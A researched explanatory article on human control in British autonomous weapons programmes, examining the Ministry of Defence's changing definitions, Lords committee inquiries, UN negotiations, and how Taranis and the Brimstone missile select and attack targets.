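# Human control in British autonomous weapons programmes: Taranis, Brimstone, NavyX and Asgard

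## How Britain defines an autonomous weapon and human control

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that watches over the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Since 2006 the British Ministry of Defence has paid for several systems that find, select or help to attack targets with little human input. They include Taranis, a combat drone built to test technology; Brimstone, a missile that aircraft fire at vehicles; the uncrewed boats of NavyX, the Royal Navy's trials unit; and Asgard, an Army network that connects sensors to weapons.

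Whether any of these programmes involves an autonomous weapon depends heavily on whose definition is used. For years the Ministry of Defence used one so demanding that no existing machine met it. It then dropped that definition and has declined to adopt another. Instead, it has a policy on human involvement, and most of the British debate since 2022 has been about what that policy requires.

### In the loop and on the loop

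A human is "in the loop" when the system cannot attack until a person approves. Suppose a drone searches an area for one type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The Ministry of Defence used almost exactly this example in *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) and judged such an attack legally no different from one by a crewed aircraft.

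A human is "on the loop" when the system can attack unless a person stops it. The usual examples are Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and C-RAM, its counterpart on land against rockets and mortar shells. In automatic mode the gun detects the threat and fires, while an operator watches and can switch it off. The 2011 note mentions the use of both systems in Afghanistan and accepts that a person had no time to start the response. It is fair to ask how much the operator's veto is worth when a shell is a few seconds away. The ministry answered that holding fire would do more damage than the gun was likely to do.

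Both phrases describe how people and a machine work together, so the same gun can fall under either, depending on the mode its crew selects. Neither phrase fits well when nobody can recall a weapon after launch, as with Brimstone.

### Two definitions

The British definition comes from Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, published in 2011. The Ministry of Defence repeated it without substantive change in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, 2017).

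| | Red Cross | British doctrine, 2011 and 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The test | Can the weapon select and attack targets without human intervention? | Can the system understand "higher-level intent and direction", and choose its own course of action to bring about a desired state? |
| What decides the matter | What the weapon does | What the system understands |
| A gun that fires by itself at incoming shells | Autonomous | Automated |

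The ministry used "automated" for systems that did not meet its threshold for autonomy. An automated system responds to inputs from its sensors by following a pre-defined set of rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system's overall activity would be predictable, but its individual actions might not be.

Many machines meet part of the British definition, because they can choose between alternatives without a person's help. The requirement for "understanding" excludes them. According to the 2011 paper, autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would understand a situation as well as a human being. The paper said that no unmanned aircraft in service or in development met that standard, which ruled out Taranis. It also said that future systems, however complex and whatever their makers called them, would count only as automated so long as they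 could be shown to follow instructions and lacked human-level understanding. Every computer program follows instructions, so it is hard to think of a machine, then or now, that the ministry would have had to call autonomous.

The same document considers an aircraft that fires based on its own sensors, without human approval. It calls this "only a small technical step" from existing practice and discusses it under the heading of increasing automation, but under the Red Cross definition such an aircraft is clearly an autonomous weapon. The document also predicts that the step would not be lawful soon, because the aircraft would have to tell soldiers from civilians and weigh civilian harm against military gain, and software would be unable to do either for years.

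There is a case for drawing the line at predictability. The 2011 note places legal responsibility on the last person to order a particular action, which assumes that the machine will then behave as expected. According to the note, this assumption weakens as missions grow longer and more complex, so the responsible person would have to supervise throughout. But a machine can become unpredictable long before it understands anything. Software that has learned to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures may behave in ways its developers did not expect and still have no understanding of a commander's intent, so it fits neither of the ministry's categories well.

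The definition was useful to ministers because it let the ministry state in 2017 that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, and add in the same paragraph that such systems did not exist and might never exist. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, argued that a pledge of this kind could sound progressive while placing no limit on what Britain actually built. The 2011 note contains a promise that does not depend on the definition. It says the ministry had no intention of developing systems that work without human intervention in the "weapon command and control chain". What this rules out depends largely on how long the chain is, since it also includes the person who launched a missile some minutes earlier.

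### "Clearly out of step"

In April 2018 the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, found the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of other governments, as Article 36 reported in *Lords AI committee*. Weapons were one subject among many in the committee's ten-month inquiry, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The Scottish political magazine Holyrood adds, in *UK Government is at risk of "stumbling into dangerous territory"*, that the peers meant most other NATO members, including the United States.

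The peers worried that Britain could contribute little to talks on autonomous weapons if it defined them so narrowly that none existed, and that this would make an agreed definition harder to reach. They also worried that Britain's own forces might gradually use more autonomous weapons without anybody having decided that they should. The committee wanted a panel of military and AI experts to produce a new definition within eight months, the same as or similar to what the rest of the world used.

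The ministry answered within about two weeks. In its written reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2018), it said it had "no plans to change the definition" because the United Nations expert group on the subject had not agreed on one. The government published its formal response to the committee, *AI in the UK* (2018), at the end of June. UNA-UK, a charity that promotes the United Nations in Britain, called the ministry's refusal in that response "highly surprising". The ministry had acknowledged in its 2017 doctrine that other countries and industry used the terms differently.

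The Lords had asked the ministry to move its definition towards those other governments were already using. The ministry was right that no agreed UN definition existed, but it could have made that change without waiting for one.

### From a definition to a policy

The ministry dropped its old definition in stages. It withdrew the 2017 publication and replaced it with a general doctrine on air power. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the next Lords inquiry in 2023, the academic Tom Watts described the old definition as withdrawn. He advised against bringing back "higher-level intent" because it set a very high and possibly unattainable bar.

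In June 2022, the ministry published a Defence AI Strategy and an accompanying policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. In the statement, the ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. These functions are almost the same as those in the Red Cross definition, so the policy covers weapons that the old doctrine had treated as merely automated. A witness to the 2023 inquiry, in evidence published by UK Parliament, said the government seemed uncomfortable with the words "autonomous weapons systems" but had at least offered a phrase that others could work with. The witness added that the work of defining that phrase "has yet to be done".

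That second inquiry, by a Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. The title of Parliament's own summary, *Aspiration vs reality*, reflects the verdict on the government's approach. The committee again asked for a definition and this time drafted one. A "fully" autonomous weapon could, once switched on, find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by its operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have some decision-making autonomy in those functions.

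In February 2024 the government refused to adopt an official definition. The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) gives more candid reasons than the government gave in 2018. The ministry argued that people in the international debate tend to treat any official definition as a first step towards a ban, and that a ban would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It also argued that the laws of war already forbid the irresponsible uses that worried the committee. Finally, it said that a definition based on what a system could do ignores the controls on its use, so a ban might cover even a weapon whose users never let it act by itself.

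In *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), the campaign group Drone Wars UK mocked the first reason, taking the ministry to mean that adopting a definition would leave Britain more exposed to Russian attack. That is a little unfair, since the ministry feared the treaty that might follow. But this fear looks overdone, because the United States has a definition and still resists binding rules. The point about controls is better. A gun like Phalanx has an automatic mode whether or not its crew ever selects it, and a rule about capability alone would treat cautious and reckless crews alike. However, that is an argument about how to write a prohibition, since a government can define a class of weapons and still permit some of them.

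### What the ministry means by human involvement

In the same response the ministry explained its standard. "Context" covers the purpose of the system, the surroundings, the threat, the risks in the system's behaviour and the regulations that apply. A battle at sea, or a fast defence against air attack, might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would. "Human involvement" means that authorised and qualified people, some of them far from the fighting, exercise judgement at many points in a system's life. They test the system and train its operators before use, choose its settings and watch its performance during use, and investigate and update it afterwards.

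This differs from the 2011 note, which placed responsibility with whoever gave the last order. The ministry insists that accountability can never pass to a machine, and says it will assign it through the chain of command, the rules of engagement and named officials responsible for safety. Lawyers must also review each new weapon before it enters service, as required by Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The Lords wanted proof that such a review could handle a weapon that keeps learning after deployment, and asked the ministry to set thresholds for when a new review is needed.

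The response promised a defence-wide policy document to guide how all this is applied day to day. The document, Joint Service Publication 936, was issued in 2024 and is meant to turn the ministry's ethical principles for AI into directions for the teams that buy and build systems and the commanders who use them.

Critics say the standard still sets no minimum. In a Lords debate in April 2024, recorded by Parallel Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), a committee member observed that the 2022 statement acknowledges a line that machines must not cross in combat decisions but lacks detail on where that line is.

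In May 2026 the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which briefs members of both houses, used a different phrase, "meaningful human control", to describe British policy. It added that Britain does not currently use lethal autonomous weapons. The ministry also uses the phrase. It said in 2024 that people exercise meaningful human control through context-appropriate human involvement, as though involvement were simply the means to control.

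Many states and campaigners use "meaningful human control" for a stricter standard, under which a person must understand, and be able to decide on, each use of force. For example, a ship's defensive gun that engineers have tested, lawyers have reviewed and the captain has switched to automatic may destroy an incoming missile that none of the crew had noticed. Human control can be adequate here under the British standard, because people made careful decisions at each stage before the shot, but it fails the stricter one because nobody was able to decide on the shot itself. Few people worry about this when the target is a missile, but the difference between the standards starts to matter if the same arrangement is used against vehicles in a town. The ministry would want more human control there, but it has not said how much, and it would judge for itself whether there was enough.

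The lifecycle approach has an advantage in that better testing and training may protect civilians more than an additional approval step would. An operator who approves every strike without understanding how the software chose the target is in the loop but has very little control. However, the approach gives outsiders no way to tell when it has failed. Under the stricter standard, they can at least ask who decided on a given strike and what they knew.

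### Britain at the United Nations

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols, including one on blinding lasers. Decisions need consensus, so any of the 128 member countries can block an agreement. In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported that work as a basis for negotiations, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a group that tracks national positions.

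In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating a new protocol, with 25 days of talks in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Britain was not among them. When an MP asked that month how Britain was working with others to regulate military AI, the Foreign Office listed a UN resolution it had co-sponsored, an international process on responsible military AI and its work with NATO. It spoke of building understanding and of "practical risk-reduction measures", but did not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons (UK Parliament, 2026, *Armed Conflict*).

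That fits the government's 2024 position, which it has not publicly revised. Britain holds that existing law is enough, opposes autonomous weapons that would operate outside meaningful human control, and wants to remain free to develop others. It therefore opposes a new ban but accepts some limits, which it applies to itself.

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Two days in, the ICRC, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control. Russia blocked formal negotiations, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, and on 21 November the members settled for two more years of discussion. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's head of disarmament called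 this a significant achievement, while the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The agreement changes nothing yet for British weapons, which remain subject to the laws of war and, beyond those, to the ministry's own policy.

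## Taranis: how the drone looked for targets and what critics made of it

Taranis is a jet-powered drone about the size of a Hawk, the RAF's training jet, with no tail and a shape that makes it hard to detect on radar. The Ministry of Defence and a team of companies led by BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company, built just one, to find out whether Britain could make an uncrewed aircraft that would fly deep into defended territory, find a target and strike it. The ministry did not intend to send Taranis itself to war, but critics of autonomous weapons still took it seriously. BAE's engineers later described its flights in enough detail to show what the aircraft did by itself and where it had to wait for a person.

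### One aircraft and a growing bill

The Ministry of Defence announced the contract in December 2006, according to the trade website Airforce Technology. BAE worked on the autonomy with QinetiQ, a company that began as part of the government's defence laboratories. The ministry unveiled the aircraft in July 2010 at BAE's factory in Warton, Lancashire, and expected to fly it the next year. Taranis first flew two years late, on 10 August 2013, for 15 minutes, according to the ministry's *First flight trials of Taranis aircraft* (2014). It flew from Woomera, a large test range in the Australian outback, but a year later the ministry still did not allow BAE to name the place.

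In the first phase of trials, the aircraft carried an ordinary instrument boom on its nose and protruding aerials. For the second, in the winter of 2013–14, the engineers replaced these with flush fittings and flew it in its full stealth form. The date of the third phase is less certain. 50 Sky Shades' *Taranis to enter third testing phase* (2015) reports that an RAF officer on the ministry's drone team told a conference in autumn 2015 that the phase was still to come. *Third Series of Test Flights Completed by All-British UCAV* (2015), published in December by the aviation magazine AIN, dates the end of the trials to November. The August 2015 date in AIN's report on a talk by BAE's engineers is therefore probably a mistake. BAE and the ministry discussed a fourth phase in 2016, but there is no sign that it took place.

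The published cost of Taranis rose over time. Owen's *The Few become none*, in the Independent newspaper, put it at £124.5 million in 2006 and £185 million in 2014. Press coverage of the 2010 unveiling gave £143 million. By mid-2016 the total had just passed £200 million, and AIN thought another £40 million likely. The ministry and the companies split the cost evenly, so the public share was roughly £100 million.

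### Three flight modes

The fullest public account of how Taranis worked is a 2016 talk by three BAE staff to the Royal Aeronautical Society, which AIN's *Taranis Flight Test Details Described* (2016) covers. The aircraft had three flight modes, which the engineers called automatic, autonomous and manual.

Automatic mode resembled an airliner's autopilot. The aircraft followed a route of waypoints that planners had set before take-off. Each waypoint had instructions on matters such as speed, height, how tightly to turn and when to lower the wheels. The second test flight had 47 waypoints.

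Manual mode was a backup for bringing the aircraft home if something failed. The team never needed it, but they switched it on once for 90 seconds so that the test pilots could check whether the aircraft handled as it had in the simulator.

Taranis searched for targets in autonomous mode. Its software plotted a route within fixed limits and compared what the sensor picked up with a list of criteria. The flight test manager, Jon Wiggall, said that in this mode the aircraft "thinks for itself", which overstates what the software did. But the aircraft did determine the route and the timing of any discovery, and nobody on the ground knew either in advance.

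### One search from start to finish

The aircraft began a mission by flying to the search area along a pre-programmed path. *Taranis*, a BAE Systems leaflet from before the first flights, calls this path a corridor in the sky. At a waypoint chosen by the planners, the aircraft switched to autonomous mode and entered a box of airspace, where it steered itself while its sensor looked for targets such as vehicles or aircraft shelters. During the search, the test team inserted "pop-up" threats, such as an anti-aircraft missile system that had not been in the plan, to see whether the aircraft would find a way round them. AIN does not report how well it did.

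When something matched the criteria, the aircraft sent an image to the ground station, where a mission commander examined it. The aircraft planned its approach and strike only if the commander approved. It then made a simulated attack and assessed the damage. If the target had survived, the aircraft could attack again only with further authorisation. It left autonomous mode at another set waypoint and flew home.

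This process keeps a human in the loop for the first attack and every repeat. The accounts differ a little on how often the commander had to act. Wiggall described one approval, before the aircraft planned its attack. In BAE's leaflet, the commander verifies the target and authorises the simulated release of a weapon, which sounds like two decisions. The difference would matter in a war, because a bus could drive up to the target between the approval and the strike.

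The ground station held eleven people for one drone: the commander, a pilot, two operators for the aircraft's systems and its sensor, a test engineer, a range safety officer and five specialists. The chief test pilot called the room "crowded". An operational version would presumably need far fewer people, and each would have more to watch.

### Flown, simulated or secret

BAE's engineering director, Chris Garside, told reporters that during the second phase the team flew a complete mission, including take-off, search, detection and location of a target, and landing (AIN, *Thundering Success for Taranis UCAV Demonstrator*, 2014).

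The attack was simulated, and there is no good evidence that Taranis ever released a weapon. Airforce Technology lists plans only for emulated releases, and in early 2014 the aircraft had no working weapons bay. Garside would not discuss weapons. AIN understood that the British programme did not include a weapons drop, whereas Neuron, a similar demonstrator that France was building with other European countries, was about to make one.

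Much else is still secret. BAE would not say how many flights Taranis made or how many hours it spent in the air, and in 2016 the ministry had not cleared the engineers to talk about the third phase. AIN understood that one of that phase's main aims was to prove how small the aircraft looked on radar. Owen reported that the designers boasted of an aircraft able to destroy targets, dodge missiles and fight off enemy aircraft with no human help, but nobody has backed up these claims in public. The closest thing in the engineers' account is the aircraft's response to pop-up threats, but avoiding a missile site is far less than fighting off enemy aircraft.

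The setting also made the software's task easier. Woomera offered what Wiggall called a "sterile area" and very little electronic interference. A search there can show that an aircraft can find a vehicle in a desert, but it provides little evidence of whether the same aircraft could tell an army lorry from a farmer's.

### A promise and its critics

When Taranis was unveiled in 2010, the Ministry of Defence gave an assurance in *New Taranis combat aircraft thunders into view* that any later aircraft of this kind, if they entered service, would "at all times be under the control of highly trained military crews". The ministry also said in the announcement that Taranis would test the possibility of the first "autonomous" stealth combat drone. Taranis was not autonomous by the definition that the ministry adopted a year later.

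Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, brought Taranis into the international debate. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) wrote that no state had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy. He then listed systems with partial autonomy, including Taranis, the Phalanx gun and Harpy, an Israeli weapon that hunts for radars. He wrote that Taranis could search for and identify enemies by itself but could attack only when mission command authorised it.

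Heyns worried that states' good intentions might not last, but did not accuse Britain of building a killer robot. Governments first used aeroplanes in war only for surveillance, Heyns pointed out, and ruled out attacks because of the harm they expected. They later changed their minds, and the same thing happened with drones. Because robotics advances in small steps, Heyns feared that states could arrive at fully autonomous weapons almost without noticing.

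In an April 2016 briefing, *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the British campaign group Article 36 argued that the Taranis tests cast doubt on the government's assurances. Two months later, BAE's Taranis programme manager, Clive Marrison, told the Daily Express that British rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fire, were "highly likely" to keep requiring a human decision on targets, but that they "could change". The Times reported that BAE was working on the assumption that the armed forces might one day want a drone able to strike without approval.

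The ministry replied in a statement published by UK Defence Journal. It made the pledge that it would repeat in its 2017 doctrine, and added that its weapons would always be under human control.

Burt (2018), in *Off the Leash*, a study for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, used these remarks in a wider case against fully autonomous weapons. According to Burt, Taranis "appears to have the capacity" to identify and attack targets autonomously. If so, human approval would be a policy that a government could change without designing a new aircraft. Burt argued that drones are suited to becoming autonomous because engineers can "bolt on" one new function at a time. He called on Britain to support a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, require human control over every attack, and publish a yearly list of the military AI research it funds.

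The Register's *Yikes. UK military looking into building 'fully autonomous' killer drone tech* reports the ministry's answer. A spokesman said the ministry had no intent to develop weapons that work "entirely without human input", and repeated its promise of human control. The commitment on human input rules out very little. People set the area that Taranis searched and wrote the criteria for its targets, so the aircraft would still have had plenty of human input without the mission commander's approval. Yet without that approval, and once armed, it would have met the Red Cross definition. The promise of human control is stronger, but how much stronger depends on what the ministry means by control.

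### What the capability shows about intentions

The two parts of Burt's case are not equally well supported. The technical part is plausible because Taranis planned and flew the simulated attack by itself once the commander approved, so the software would need little change to continue without waiting for approval. The BAE spokesperson who told Owen that people "would be able to programme these aircraft however they wanted" more or less conceded this. An air vice-marshal at the ministry told Owen that the aircraft could fly itself but "will not be used in that way", which is a statement about policy.

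Still, nobody outside the programme knows whether Taranis ever attacked without approval, even in simulation. Burt relied on Marrison for this point, and Marrison was talking about what a customer might want later. Even if Taranis could fire without permission, the desert trials leave open whether it could choose targets well enough for any commander to let it.

The drone's ability to search on its own is weak evidence of whether the ministry wanted a human to approve each strike, because a ministry determined to keep a person in charge would have built much the same aircraft. A stealth drone that talks to its base all the time risks giving itself away, so it has to fly and search alone and get in touch when it has found something. At the Farnborough air show in 2016, BAE showed visitors a scenario in which the drone goes silent, finds some missile sites, and then renews contact so that the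 mission commander can look at the target and give permission.

The same scenario also shows why Heyns's worry is hard to dismiss. The approval step works only if the drone can reach its commander. Wiggall mentioned that the aircraft's own manoeuvres could block the radio link to the ground station, and an enemy would try to jam it. A drone that needs permission and cannot get it has to return without dropping its bombs. Heyns lists broken communications behind enemy lines among the reasons states have for removing the human. A government that sincerely supported human control in 2010 could find it a disadvantage during a war.

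Taranis is poor evidence that Britain planned to let drones attack by themselves, so I would make the critics' case more modestly than Burt does.

It is better evidence that the only barrier was a policy, which the ministry can rewrite without asking Parliament. Britain also had no general rule requiring approval for each target. Brimstone, a missile already in service, can pick out a vehicle after launch without anyone approving the choice.

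### Regulation or a ban

After BAE revealed the first flights, an article in The Conversation accepted that Taranis was a step towards "killer robots" that choose their own targets, but argued for regulating them like medicines rather than banning them. Regulators test a new drug, license it if it is safe enough, and take responsibility for the overall result, even though some patients will suffer side effects. In the same way, a state could test an autonomous weapon and allow its use only once it complied with the laws of war at least as reliably as soldiers do.

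This makes the body that approved a weapon responsible when it kills the wrong people, which answers a common objection that nobody would be. It also sets a standard that a weapon could fail. But unlike a drug regulator, which doesn't make the drugs it reviews, the ministry both commissions British weapons and reviews whether they are lawful. An enemy, unlike a patient in a drug trial, will also try to defeat the test, and once it learns what a drone looks for, it will disguise tanks as something else or park them beside a hospital.

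Heyns took a position between the two camps. In his 2013 report, he accepted that robots might sometimes protect civilians better than frightened soldiers, since a robot can hold its fire until someone shoots at it. He asked states to adopt national moratoria while they worked out the rules, which would have stopped some work without permanently deciding the matter.

### From Taranis to Brontanax

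In 2014 Britain and France agreed on a £120 million study for a joint aircraft, which drew on Taranis and Neuron. BAE's chief engineer on Taranis said that the study covered ethics as well as engineering, and that keeping a "man-in-the-loop" was an important part of it. In March 2016 the governments promised £1.5 billion for a prototype, according to Defense News' *UK considers further unmanned combat air vehicle tests* (2016), and they hoped to have demonstrators by 2025.

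The joint drone lapsed without producing a prototype after France turned to a new fighter project with Germany in 2017 and Britain launched its own, Tempest, in 2018. Project Mosquito, a smaller British attempt, was to produce an uncrewed fighter by 2023, but the ministry cancelled it in 2022. Newdick (2026), in *UK Unveils Storm Fighter Loyal Wingman Program*, suspects that its budget of about $41 million over three years was too small.

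The RAF returned to the idea in July 2026. The government's new investment plan set aside £300 million for drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, and ministers named the programme Storm Fighter. On 22 July BAE unveiled Brontanax, a drone about as big as Taranis. BAE spent hundreds of millions of pounds of its own money on it, Young (2026) reported for Reuters in *UK’s BAE enters uncrewed fighter competition with ‘Brontanax’*. The company hopes to sell it for under a quarter of the price of a fighter. The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, adopted it as a demonstrator and promised a first flight in 2027. The RAF wants a drone of this kind in service around the turn of the decade, according to Jennings (2026) in *Farnborough 2026*.

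Unlike Taranis, Brontanax is openly intended for sale as a combat aircraft. According to Defence Leaders' *UK unveils first uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft, Brontanax*, it is for electronic warfare and precision strikes on air and ground targets. It would also work beside piloted jets such as the Typhoon, which raises the question, left open by BAE at its 2016 display, of whether the leader of a Typhoon formation might take control of the drone. That person would be close by and easier to reach than a ground station, but would also be flying a fighter, without the ten colleagues who sat with the mission commander at Woomera. When Newdick wrote in mid-July, the RAF had not yet published formal requirements for Storm Fighter.

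## Brimstone: what the missile decides after launch

Taranis never attacked anything, so the argument over it was about what a later aircraft might do. Brimstone has been in RAF service since March 2005 and has destroyed vehicles in several wars. In one of its modes, the crew sets an area for the missile to search, and the missile picks which vehicle to hit after launch, without anyone approving the choice. Britain has therefore had a weapon that can select its own target for more than twenty years, and for much of that time ministers have said that the country has no fully autonomous weapons.

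The RAF wanted the missile to be autonomous. Its requirement dates from the early 1980s, according to Think Defence, a British website that has traced the missile's history. Planners expected Soviet tanks to heavily outnumber NATO's, and Soviet guns to shoot down many of the crews who flew over the tanks with cluster bombs. They wanted a weapon that a crew could release from a distance, in any weather, before turning for home. The Soviet Union had gone by the time the ministry ordered Brimstone in 1996, but the specification still called for a completely autonomous weapon.

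### The seeker and its instructions

Brimstone's seeker, the sensor and software in its nose, uses a 94-gigahertz radar with a wavelength of about three millimetres. Waves this short show a vehicle's shape in detail, and rain, fog and smoke hardly affect them. The radar sweeps the ground ahead in strips as the missile flies forward. A computer compares each echo with a library of signatures for tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and air-defence vehicles. According to an RAF description quoted in *Defining the Scope of Autonomy* (Marsh, 2014), the missile ignores echoes that do not match, such as those from cars, buses or buildings, and keeps searching.

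The crew's control lies in the data they load before launch. Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, a briefing by the weapons leader of an RAF squadron, lists these:

- the target's position, as latitude, longitude and altitude
- the distance at which the search starts, so that the missile can pass over friendly troops with its seeker off
- the distance at which the search stops
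- the distance at which the missile destroys itself
- the attack mode

The attack mode sets how several missiles divide the task. In a point attack, they all search the same area. In a column attack, each missile targets a different vehicle along the line, according to the order in which the missiles left the aircraft. In an area attack, each missile searches its own patch of ground.

Mulholland reported that in trials in 2005 the RAF fired 22 missiles at stationary and moving targets, and 21 hit. The figures do not show whether the testers placed any civilian vehicles among the armoured vehicles.

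### A shot at vehicles out of sight

Suppose a surveillance aircraft reports tanks behind a ridge. The crew of a fighter several kilometres away receive the position, or enter it themselves, and set the limits. They fire and turn away. The missile climbs or descends to its cruising height and flies towards the area on autopilot with its radar off. The radar turns on at the start-search point. When an echo matches the library, the missile locks on to that vehicle, calculates the best place to hit it and dives. If nothing matches before the stop-search point, the missile stops searching and destroys itself at the set distance.

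Human judgement must come before launch because there is so little time for it during the search. For illustration, a missile flying at about 450 metres a second would cross a search area 4.5 kilometres long in ten seconds. Even if it sent back pictures (in 2006 a data link was still on the RAF's list of future improvements), an operator would have a few seconds to find the vehicle in the image, judge it and react.

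The missile's speed also helps the crew. It flies 12 kilometres in less than half a minute, so most of what the crew knew at launch is still true when the missile arrives. However, a bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 350 metres in that time.

### Three modes

That shot uses one of three modes in MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023), a datasheet from the missile's European manufacturer.

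In laser-only mode, someone in the launching aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, and the missile homes in on the reflected light. MBDA recommends this mode for stationary targets that show up poorly on radar.

The second mode uses laser and radar together against fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, where it is hard to hold a laser spot steady. A person marks the vehicle with the laser, and the radar helps the missile follow it. In a 2013 test described by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the missile used the laser to find a target moving at 70 miles an hour, then switched to radar for the last stretch. It is unclear from public descriptions whether an operator can still call off the attack after the switch.

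The third mode is fire-and-forget against several targets at once. A crew who can see a vehicle may designate it before release, but the missile selects the targets itself when they are out of the crew's sight.

| Mode | Who picks the target, and when | Red Cross definition | British definition of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser only | A person, who keeps the laser on it until impact | Not autonomous | Automated |
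| Laser with radar | A person, who marks it before the radar takes over | Not autonomous | Automated |
| Fire-and-forget, targets out of sight | The missile, seconds before impact | Autonomous | Automated |

The last column is the same in every row, because no version of Brimstone understands what its commander wants. The Red Cross test separates the modes, but it is awkward to apply to a missile whose mode the aircrew can change from the cockpit. A strict reader might call Brimstone autonomous in every mode, because it is capable of selecting and attacking targets by itself.

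### Why the RAF added a laser

The original Brimstone was nearly useless in Afghanistan, where the enemy drove pickups and motorcycles or sheltered in houses, with civilians all around. *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, a 2012 American trade article from Defense Media Network, reports that the rules of engagement required a person to watch each attack until impact.

The rules themselves are not public, so this rests on second-hand accounts, which agree with each other. Lake writes in *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success* that in 2007 the RAF urgently requested a weapon with a "man-in-the-loop" that it could use under restrictive rules. The manufacturer, MBDA, advertises an "Operator-In-The-Loop capability to meet restrictive rules of engagement" in *Brimstone* (2017).

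QinetiQ engineers Britton, Manchanda and Salmond had anticipated the problem in *Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors*, ministry-funded work they presented in May 2005, two months after Brimstone entered service. They expected the rules to change a seeker's job from engaging "a valid target" to engaging "the nominated target". Brimstone's radar was built for the first job and could find a tank, but in Afghanistan the crew needed to hit one particular truck.

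Their own solution was to send the weapon a map of everything around the target, including objects it must avoid. The seeker would match the map against its own picture and calculate how likely it was to have found the right vehicle. This would have let the aircraft stay well away from air defences, but it needed an advanced seeker and, for moving targets, a data link. A laser was simpler. Developing the new version cost about £10 million, against £370 million for the original missile, and it entered service in December 2008. The RAF first fired a Brimstone in combat in Afghanistan in June 2009.

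Defense Media Network claims that a school bus full of children looks much the same to the missile's radar as a pickup full of insurgents, whereas the RAF said that the missile rejects buses. Both claims can be true. A seeker looking for tanks should reject both vehicles, but when the target is a pickup, a signature broad enough to include it may also include the bus.

### Sebha, and what is not known about Ukraine

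The best-documented combat use of the radar-only mode came in Libya on 15 September 2011. NATO had located a large group of Colonel Gaddafi's armoured vehicles near Sebha, a desert town some 400 miles south of Tripoli. According to Lake, two Tornados attacked them with 24 missiles. The first aircraft fired six, the second fired twelve, and the first then fired six more. Think Defence gives the total as 22. The missiles were the original type, which had no laser guidance.

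The ministry confirmed the method the next day in *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*. It said crews in Libya and Afghanistan had previously fired Brimstones one at a time, using laser guidance. This was the first salvo, with radar guiding each missile to a separate target. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and the ministry thought the missiles had probably destroyed or badly damaged others. That leaves up to 17 missiles without a confirmed result. Some may have hit vehicles that did not burn, or found no target and self-destructed. CSIS notes that nobody reported harm to civilians, though few people would have been there to report it.

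CSIS also gives a hit rate of over 98 per cent for Brimstone in Libya. Nearly all the shots before Sebha were laser-guided, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the missile selects targets autonomously.

Britain began sending Brimstones to Ukraine in 2022, and Ukrainian forces fired them from converted commercial trucks. RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* quotes Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the London institute, who described the missile as finding and killing vehicles in a "target grid" that its operators assign. The article calls it the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the war. Bronk added that the missiles communicate with one another to avoid hitting the same target twice, but according to the RAF's 2006 briefing, they avoid this by following instructions fixed at launch.

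The public record does not show which mode the Ukrainians used. Footage from May 2022, reported in UK Defence Journal's *British Brimstone missiles filmed destroying Russian tanks*, shows two vehicles hit in quick succession, supposedly deep behind the front. Radar guidance would explain the hits, because holding a laser on tanks that far back would be hard, but a drone could have done it. The public record also does not show which mode the RAF used for the 230 Brimstones it fired in Iraq and Syria between November 2014 and September 2016.

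### Has the crew made the decision?

The Ministry of Defence's general position is that people choose the targets before launch. When asked in Parliament how it stops another kind of self-guiding munition from confusing civilian and military targets, it replied that "the targeting process, not the weapon" handles discrimination, proportionality and precautions. By the same argument, because a Brimstone crew has fixed the area, time and type of target, it has decided to attack whatever the missile hits.

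This argument is stronger than it may sound, because a gunner who shells a column of tanks does not choose each vehicle either. A shell that lands on a passing car will destroy it, while Brimstone should not target the car. The cluster bombs Brimstone was meant to replace scattered bomblets over the whole area, and some lay unexploded for years. If those older weapons count as being under human control, it is hard to explain why a more selective one does not.

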